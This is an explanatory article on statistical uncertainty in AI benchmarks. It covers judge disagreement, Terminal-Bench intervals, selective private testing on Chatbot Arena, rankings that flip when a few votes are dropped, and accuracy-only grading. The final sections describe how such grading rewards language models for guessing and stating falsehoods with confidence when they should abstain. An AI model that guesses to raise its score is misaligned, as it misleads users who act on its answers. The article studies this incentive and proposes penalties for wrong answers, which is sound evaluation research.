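The statistical model treats yes-or-no verdicts as ordinary numbers, which works well when the average is between about 30% and 70%. At an average of 94% safe, the ranking of the sources is probably right, but the exact percentages are less certain. The model also assumes that ambiguous items are no more sensitive to wording than clear ones, which is unlikely. Messing simulated several violations of the assumptions and found that they biased the predictions by at most 9%. All the demonstrations were in English.

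AILuminate's own evaluator was not part of the study, so the 43.8% cannot be read as the error in its official grades. Using a single evaluator makes verdicts consistent, but it doesn't show that another equally good evaluator would agree. Messing lists MLCommons as an affiliation, though it is not obvious which result the consortium would have preferred. Disagreement among judges about safety is awkward for the publisher of a safety benchmark, but it also supports the case for more elaborate benchmarks. A replication with more judges and human labels, by someone unaffiliated with MLCommons, would be more useful than speculating about motives.

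### Neighbours on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

Uncertainty in a pipeline can affect decisions even without a judge. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on work at a computer's command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which had 89 tasks, each with its own computing environment and automated tests. An attempt counts only if it passes every test. The leaderboard score is the average pass rate over five repetitions, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a guide to running the benchmark.

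The right interval depends on which kind of luck it should cover. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Take an agent with a score of 65%, and suppose that two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.6. There are three ways to compute the standard error from its 445 attempts:

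| Assumption | Standard error | Lead needed over a similar agent |
|---|---|---|
| The 89 tasks are all that matter | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| All 445 attempts are independent | 2.3 points | 6 points |
| The 89 tasks are a sample of similar tasks | 4.2 points | 12 points |

The last column gives the smallest lead that would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the two agents' errors were independent. The first row is legitimate but narrow, since it covers only these particular tasks. The third row is for a company that wants to use the agent on its own work, provided that work resembles the tasks. The second row is wrong for both purposes, because five attempts at one task give less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

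Messing compared the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to wider ones that allowed for more sources of error. The published intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring entries, and the wider ones separated none. The scores therefore gave buyers no good statistical reason to pay more for the third-place agent than for the fourth.

Entries far apart on the leaderboard can differ clearly even when no two neighbours do. Neighbours may still differ in quality, so if two agents cost the same, choosing the higher scorer is still reasonable. But the result is a reason not to treat each rank as an achievement, or to withhold a contract just because an agent came second.

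Checking whether two intervals overlap is also a crude test when both agents attempted the same tasks. Wang recommends paired comparisons, which measure the difference between two models on each question. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, much of the data noise cancels. In the example above, a correlation of 0.6 between the agents' results on each task would reduce the lead needed from 12 points to about 7. An evaluator who publishes only separate intervals therefore makes some real differences look doubtful. Publishing the result of every attempt would let readers make the paired comparison themselves.

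Some variation comes from the computing resources used to run the benchmark. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six different resource limits. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, mainly because fewer runs crashed. Under the strictest limits, a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The benchmark's leaderboard ran on a more lenient system, so a developer's figure and the leaderboard's could differ for reasons unrelated to the model. In Messing's framework, different harnesses count as different prompts, but variation from the machine has no separate term.

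Version 2.0 is no longer current. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks for version 4.0, including two that the latest models always solved and two with public solutions. It also fixed 19 tasks with problems that users had reported or the team had found in its own runs. A confidence interval would not have accounted for a badly specified task, because the same fault affects every attempt.

### Which accuracy the interval describes

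*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses the choice between the first and third rows of the Terminal-Bench table. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without saying whether it estimates benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter drew a similar distinction for schools, between how last year's pupils did and how the school would do with other children.

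On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

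Whether an interval is too narrow depends on what the reader wants the result to cover, which qualifies Messing's conclusion that intervals in AI evaluation are systematically too narrow. An interval that ignores the choice of judge is too narrow for a reader who wants a result that holds for other judges, while one that allows for the choice of questions is too wide for a reader who cares only about the questions in the test. Evaluators can avoid both errors by stating what they would change if they repeated the test.

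For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In NIST's examples, it gave scores similar to those from a simple average but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how abilities and difficulties combine, some of which an evaluator can test against the data.

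The regression also shows differences that an average hides. The models scored about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task was answering questions about small tables of data, and the other was judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same argument question varied more. This matters to anyone who needs dependable answers, because asking again helps when the answers vary but not much when they are consistently wrong.

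The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with a test. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned. NIST suggests that AI models may find different questions hard than people do, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

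In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explained how to apply ordinary experimental statistics to language models, using a comparison of two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on tests of mathematics and programming. He recommended ways to reduce noise and report results, and treated the questions themselves as a source of uncertainty. Messing's work extends the same reasoning to judges and prompts.

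One objection to the usual advice is that the familiar 95% interval relies on a normal approximation, which works well for hundreds of questions and middling scores. The approximation works badly when each category has few questions and scores are close to 100%, as is often the case in safety tests.

Suppose a system gives safe replies to 34 of 36 prompts, or 94.4%. The usual formula gives an interval from 87.0% to 101.9%, which includes impossible values. An alternative, the Wilson interval, runs from 81.9% to 98.5%. It contains the true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising, so it can never go above 100%, and it extends further below the observed rate, where there is more room for error.

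The usual formula fails when a system passes every test. If a system passes all 30 tests of some dangerous behaviour, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Reporting "100% ± 0" is worse than reporting no error bar, because a system that misbehaved 9.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 30 tests.

A Wilson interval corrects for a small number of questions, but it doesn't account for error from the judge, and it still assumes that the questions are independent. Messing's formula has a similar problem when there are few judges. Its intervals multiply the standard error by 1.96. If scores were averaged over three randomly chosen judges and there were no other source of error, the correct multiplier would be 4.3, because three judges give a very uncertain estimate of the spread between judges.

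### What benchmarks disclose and whether readers use it

Messing surveyed what ten well-known AI benchmarks report. Five give no interval or standard error: MMLU, the Open LLM Leaderboard, MT-Bench, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI. Four others report an error for the sampling of items or votes, but none of these allows for changes in the prompt or the judge. The technical paper for the tenth, AILuminate, explains how to calculate upper and lower bounds from the evaluators' rates of false "safe" and false "unsafe" verdicts, but the public leaderboard shows only the grade.

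A broad grade stops readers from making too much of tiny differences between systems in the same band, but it exaggerates tiny differences near a boundary. A system whose true rate is exactly on the line between Good and Very Good will get the higher grade about half the time, and its customers will not know how close it was. Showing the bounds beside the grade would solve this with almost no extra effort.

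Reporting only some of the uncertainty can also mislead. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard both use a language model to grade answers. The Arena-Hard paper reports that confidence intervals were separate for only 22.6% of model pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard, and presents this as evidence that Arena-Hard distinguishes models better. It probably does, since it has 500 questions instead of 80. But those intervals covered only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The test used one judge with one prompt, so the 87.4% describes how well that judge can tell models apart. Another judge might separate just as many pairs but rank some of them in a different order.

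In early 2026 the US agency NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures. Adoption would be voluntary.

Messing's survey covers benchmarks, not system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of their new models. Whatever a benchmark's rules, a developer can copy a score into a system card without its interval, or run the test with its own prompts and judge. For a safety result, a useful entry would list the judge, the prompt, the number of items and repeats, and the score under at least one other judge. Readers could then see some of the uncertainty even if the developer had not calculated it.

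It is less clear that readers would act differently. Messing shows which leaderboard entries a careful reader could tell apart but does not test what readers actually do, and NIST's summary describes no such test. There seems to be no good evidence yet that publishing intervals changes decisions about AI systems, just as there was none for school league tables. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could show one group of buyers a leaderboard with bare scores and another the same leaderboard with intervals, then compare how much each would pay for a one-point lead. A third group could see tied entries under a single rank, which might work better because readers wouldn't have to interpret intervals.

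## Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public grade AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. Academic researchers launched the site in 2023, and it has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. Investors, journalists and AI developers follow its leaderboard closely. Because visitors keep writing new prompts, developers can't just memorise the questions, but they can submit many versions of a model and publish only the one that scores best.

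### How votes become ratings

A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site's operators instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams. Each AI model has a rating R, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

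Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 10 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 51.4%, a lead of 50 to 57.1% and a lead of 100 to 64.0%. The operators choose the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood, and count a tie as half a win and half a loss. An unexpected result changes a rating more than an expected one. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating about nine times as much as a win raises it.

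The method can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never matched against each other. This works only if a chain of matches connects all the models, conditions stay the same, and the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

The rating's standard error depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model with n votes against equally strong opponents and no ties, it is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. Ties make it slightly smaller. Errors of this size matter because the leading models have such similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the top model beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 56 points, so neighbours near the top were about 3 points apart on average.

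### Testing in private

Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published rules in March 2024 that let a developer receive a model's rating privately and withdraw the model at any time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing several variants privately and publishing only the one with the highest rating breaks the assumption of fair sampling, because the developer may have chosen that variant after a lucky run of votes. Suppose ten identical variants have a true rating of 1,200 and each receives 1,000 votes. The highest of their ten measured ratings will be about 1,217 on average. The Bradley-Terry calculation treats the published variant's votes like any others, so neither its rating nor its confidence interval accounts for the nine variants that the developer dropped.

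Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million matches, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private variants, they collected about 5,800 matches from the live site in early 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Counting a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

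These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and Singh and colleagues say they may have misattributed some models. In its abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta. The researchers also could not see the private scores, so the public doesn't know whether Meta published its highest-scoring variant or by how much that variant outscored the others.

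Meta's published Llama 4 entry also differed from the version that the public could download. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). They then added the public version as a separate entry.

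### Two live tests and a simulation

Singh and colleagues submitted their own variants to measure the benefit of private testing directly. They first entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals extended about 20 points either way, so the difference between the scores had a standard error of about 15 points. A 17-point gap between identical models is therefore not unusual.

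They then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Their intervals overlapped slightly, but if the versions had been equally good, a gap this large would have occurred only about 3% of the time. One version was probably better, though perhaps by much less than 38 points.

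For larger numbers of variants, the researchers used a simulation in which the variants' average rating was 1,200. In their summary of findings, they report that the top score rose by about 100 points with 10 variants, but in their fuller description they report a rise of about 50 points with 20 variants. Adding variants cannot reduce the expected gain if everything else stays the same, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the simulation.

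Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer matches than its commercial rivals. Working for Cohere gave them a reason to look for unfair treatment, but also access to evidence that outsiders did not have. They disclose this interest and their own private tests. The leaderboard's operators have an interest too, since their site depends on developers and the public trusting its rankings.

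### The operators' reply

The operators first responded that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a developer can still see all the private scores before deciding which model to release.

In a longer response, Arena disputed the claim that the policy was unstated, saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The 2024 rules do describe anonymous testing and private results. But Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several variants, which the earlier wording had apparently left unclear. It denied favouring large companies and said that anyone could submit as many variants as the site had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had complained partly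 that smaller developers did not know they could submit several variants, which could be true even if Arena never refused anyone.

The operators' strongest objection was to the 100-point gain. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they wrote that the simulation just drew ratings from a normal distribution, so the result depended entirely on the variance the researchers chose. They simulated 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each and found that the best gained only about 11 points.

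They also said that selection bias quickly disappears as new visitors vote. It does shrink, but how fast depends on whether the old votes are kept. If the published rating combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, about half of the bias remains. Discarding the old votes at release would remove it immediately. Hays and colleagues likewise argue that private testing does not harm the ranking as long as the public score uses only new votes.

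The operators noted that the confidence intervals for the identical Aya models overlapped. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the scores showed a real difference, but it doesn't help a reader who looks only at the ranks. Hays and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the site did not allow tied ranks, so two copies of the same model would still get different places.

### Luck and real improvement

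Messing estimated how much a developer would gain by luck from 27 submissions, applying the best-of-K formula to 4,676 real Arena matches. The gain depends on who judges the matches and how many votes each model has:

| Who judges the matches | Gain with about 163 votes per model | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
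| Three AI judges with five prompts, averaged | 32 points | 7 points |

The sample had a median of 163 matches per model, while models on the live leaderboard launch with a median of 3,464 votes, about 21 times as many. With human voters, the error comes from which people vote and which prompts they write, so the additional votes reduce the gain from 45 points to 10. With a single AI judge, the gain falls much less because more matches don't reduce the judge's own error, just as more items don't on AILuminate. In the smaller sample, averaging over either judges or prompts alone gave a gain of 46 points, about the same as human voting.

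Only the first row describes the real Arena, which uses human votes. The 56-point inflation of Arena scores in Messing's discussion is for a hypothetical version with one AI judge. The 41-point projection also assumes that a developer can benefit from trying different judges or prompts, since a judge who is equally strict with every variant helps none of them win.

Messing used to work for Meta, has a financial interest in Google's parent company and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. Meta and Google had the most private variants in Singh and colleagues' count, so a low estimate would suit them. But Messing's estimate for human voting agrees well with other calculations. Scaling it to 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gives about 12 points, close to the operators' 11. The operators would also benefit from a low figure, but the simple formula for the standard error gives about 14 points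 before allowing for ties.

These estimates are much lower than 100 points because they are for variants that are all equally good. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the variants' true ratings differed, so the highest scorer also tended to be a better model. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27.

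The following table splits the winner's expected lead over the average variant into real improvement and luck. It assumes 27 variants and a standard error of 5 points for each rating, which is about right for 3,464 human votes.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |
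| 10 points | 22 points | 18 points | 4 points |
| 27 points | 55 points | 53 points | 2 points |
| 65 points | 130 points | 130 points | under 1 point |

The more the variants differ, the more the developer gains from testing them, and the smaller the share of that gain that comes from luck. If private testing added 100 points, nearly all of it would be improvement in the qualities Arena voters prefer. The 100-point figure is therefore poor evidence that developers exploit chance errors. It is probably also too high, because it implies a standard deviation of 65 points among one company's variants, which is more than the gap between first and 20th place in early 2026. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two candidates fits a smaller spread better, but one pair of models is too little evidence to be sure.

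The operators argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is partly right, and a user who shares the voters' preferences may well get a better chatbot. But those preferences are still a proxy, and a developer who picks the variant that visitors like most may end up with one that is more agreeable but no more accurate. New votes would not reveal this, because new visitors are likely to have the same tastes.

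Private testing also makes it harder to compare developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two companies. The first had better models on average but submitted only one, while the second tested several in private and ranked higher. If the second company's variants truly differed in quality, its published model may have deserved that rank, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the company was generally better at building models. Even the 10 points of luck in Messing's estimate, though far below 100, would move a model about three places near the top.

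### Training on Arena data

A developer can also learn from the prompts and votes its models receive, even if it hides no scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while the developer of a model hosted by someone else could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Submitting private variants also brings in more prompts. When the researchers increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

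Part of the dispute over these shares was about definitions. The operators said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the matches and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues separate fully open-source models from open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public but whose training data or code may not be. Fully open-source models had 8.9% of the data and open-weight models had 29.7%. The total of 38.6% is close to the operators' 40.9%.

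To see what the data might be worth, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model in the same way except for the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
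| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell slightly. The operators objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would do better with Arena's human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the real Arena's. But a correlation across existing models may not hold when a developer trains a model on this kind of data, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

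If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, which nobody has tested, the increase in the win rate would equal about 200 rating points, far more than luck would likely produce. The flat MMLU score doesn't settle whether the gain was useful, because a model could become much better at answering ordinary users' requests without knowing more facts. The experiment is good evidence that access to Arena data helps with Arena-style tests, but it doesn't show whether the model became better or just learned to write answers that GPT-4o prefers.

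Some prompts also recur, which makes old prompts more useful. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so the constant supply of new prompts protects less against overfitting than it might seem to.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without private testing, a handful of votes can decide first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing just two votes (0.003%) from one set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

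Checking every possible pair of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the difference between two models' ratings. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the ratings to confirm every ranking change they report. The method can still miss fragile rankings.

Both of the removed votes were surprising defeats for GPT-4-1106-preview, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry method gives such upsets a lot of weight. Huang and colleagues had another AI model review the two matches, and it rated the voters' choices as unusual. But a voter may have had a good reason for preferring the weaker model's answer, so an unusual choice is no reason to delete a vote.

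The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would do the most to change the leader. Removing two votes at random would almost never change it. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which a confidence interval for the difference would also have shown. In professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was likewise enough to change the top team. A developer who advertises first place based on such a small lead claims more than the votes support.

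MT-Bench was much more stable, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully written questions may explain the difference. But MT-Bench included only six models, so larger gaps between them could be a simpler explanation.

### Five proposed reforms

Singh and colleagues proposed five changes, two of which concern the removal of old models. Removing models can distort the ratings of those that remain if visitors' prompts change. In their audit, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. Those 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

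The operators' current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, and in what seems to be a newer, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The two agree on the points in this table:

| Proposed reform | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score and forbid withdrawals | Not adopted: developers receive results privately and may withdraw unreleased models |
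| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit: developers may test several variants if the site has room |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: reasons for retirement include a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose matches that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted: public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
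| List all retired models | Adopted |

The public list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The operators have also partly addressed the first proposal by marking the score of any model they tested privately before release as preliminary until it has received enough fresh votes. They originally planned to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the old votes still count afterwards.

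Publishing every score would not entirely solve the problem, because a developer could openly release several near-identical models and still benefit from whichever ranked highest. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's ratings from January 2026, and some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards with fewer votes.

As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before seeing the scores. No model could then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1,200 and B scores 1,215, B's score drops to 1,200. If A scores 1,215 and B scores 1,200, nothing changes. The developer's best score is always A's, so submitting B gives it no extra chance of a lucky score. A developer that ranks its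 models wrongly can lower its best model's score, so Hays and colleagues also propose ignoring the developer's ranking when the votes clearly contradict it. Under its current rules, Arena does not ask developers for such a ranking.

Singh and colleagues also wanted developers to disclose how many private variants they had tested. LMArena has reported more than 300 pre-release tests in total, and more than 400 public models, in the site's first two years. A count for each release would be more useful, because readers could estimate how much luck to allow for. With 3,000 votes per variant, the highest-scoring of three equally good models would gain about 4 points from luck on average, and the highest-scoring of 50 would gain about 12.

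## Accuracy-only grading and guessing by language models

Most benchmarks with an answer key give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so the headline score leaves out the tested system's uncertainty. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, a voter can reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading "I don't know" as a wrong answer helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence.

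### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a random date for a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. Over thousands of such questions, it will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know".

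Kalai and colleagues prove this in a few lines for any beliefs a test-taker may have about the right answer, as long as it knows how the grading works. Whether models learn to do what would maximise the score is more debatable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that developers use scores throughout their work to choose data, designs and training methods. If the scores measure only accuracy, each choice tends to favour versions that guess.

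Under a separate account of how errors first arise, a model learning to predict text during pretraining cannot learn a pattern behind arbitrary facts that appear only once, so some errors are likely even if the text contains none. The argument about grading is meant to explain why these errors survive later training.

Models sometimes give wrong answers without guessing. They can repeat common human misconceptions, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. If a model gives a popular myth a 95% chance of being true, a rule that discourages guessing will not stop it from repeating the myth.

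### Ten benchmarks and two models

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine marked each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply that contains factual errors gets a 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

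The survey covered ten prominent benchmarks, not a random sample. HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, also contains questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer. The survey is good evidence about the scores developers advertise, but it doesn't show how common accuracy-only grading is among all benchmarks.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, does record abstentions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the ideal is to answer as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. People often quote only the accuracy, however. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, shows what this can hide:

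| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model could match its accuracy by guessing right on just 4% of the questions it declined. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompt stated the grading rule.

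This comparison doesn't show that accuracy-only grading made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and OpenAI had an interest in a measure that made its newer model look better. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and a user who has to act on the answers would probably prefer the newer model.

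### A penalty tied to a threshold

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × L

points on average. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the evaluator sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.)

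Under plain accuracy, a model that is 20% sure of its answer earns 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should guess. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering earns it 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, at the same threshold, so it should answer.

The 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns the threshold t. If t is 0.75, a model that is 20% sure of its answer would score an average of 0.2 by answering and 0.75 by abstaining.

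Examiners have long used such penalties, for example in India's engineering entrance exam and in earlier versions of the SAT. For AI evaluations, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. They also propose doing this in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because one extra hallucination test would have little effect if all the well-known benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

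### Who sets the threshold

Ideally, the threshold would reflect the harm of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.75. But an error about what an acronym stands for matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry, and a benchmark's organisers don't know how people will use the model. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. They argue that stating the threshold still makes the grading objective, and that one model could then be the best at every threshold.

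For the two models above, the choice hardly matters. Their scores, in points per 100 questions, are 22 − 26L and 24 − 75L, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is ahead at any threshold above about 4%. The choice matters more in the 2026 paper's test of four leading models on SimpleQA. Its results, in points per question, were:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | 1-point penalty, not stated | 1-point penalty, stated |
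|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was far behind on plain accuracy, but rescoring the same answers with a 1-point penalty for wrong ones moved it up to second place. Telling the models about the penalty moved it back to last. A developer that could choose the penalty, and whether to tell the models about it, could therefore pick the scoring that favored its own model. Evaluators could prevent this by fixing several penalties in advance and publishing the results for all of them.

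Kalai and colleagues didn't intend a controlled comparison of the four models. They used default settings, and the instructions for their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5.

### Leading models told about the penalty

Stating the 1-point penalty improved all four models' scores, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

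Plain accuracy also made Claude Opus 4.5 look less knowledgeable than it was. When the prompt told the models to guess, its accuracy rose by 9 points, while the others' hardly changed. It then trailed GPT-5 by 4 points instead of 12, so most of the original gap came from its being less willing to guess.

The experiment mainly tested whether grading rewards developers for reducing hallucination. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points under plain accuracy grading, but raised every score by 3 to 12 points under grading with a stated 1-point penalty.

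The method raised scores even more, by 7 to 23 points, when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. A penalty can therefore encourage developers to reduce hallucination even if the prompt leaves it out. Kalai and colleagues also found small gains when the stated rule had no penalty, but they had changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so this result doesn't show that accuracy can reward abstention. Checking for consistency also misses an error that a model makes every time.

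### Smaller models and stated thresholds

The results for smaller models are less encouraging. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts used the 2026 paper's wording, and in some of them Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". On 500 trivia questions, the average abstention rates were:

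| Instructions | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Threshold rule and the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

If the models had been following the rule, they would have abstained more as the threshold rose. But changing the threshold had almost no effect, even though adding the line had a huge one. A sentence that allowed "I don't know" without giving a threshold raised abstention to 55%. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could easily mistake a response to the wording for a response to the penalty.

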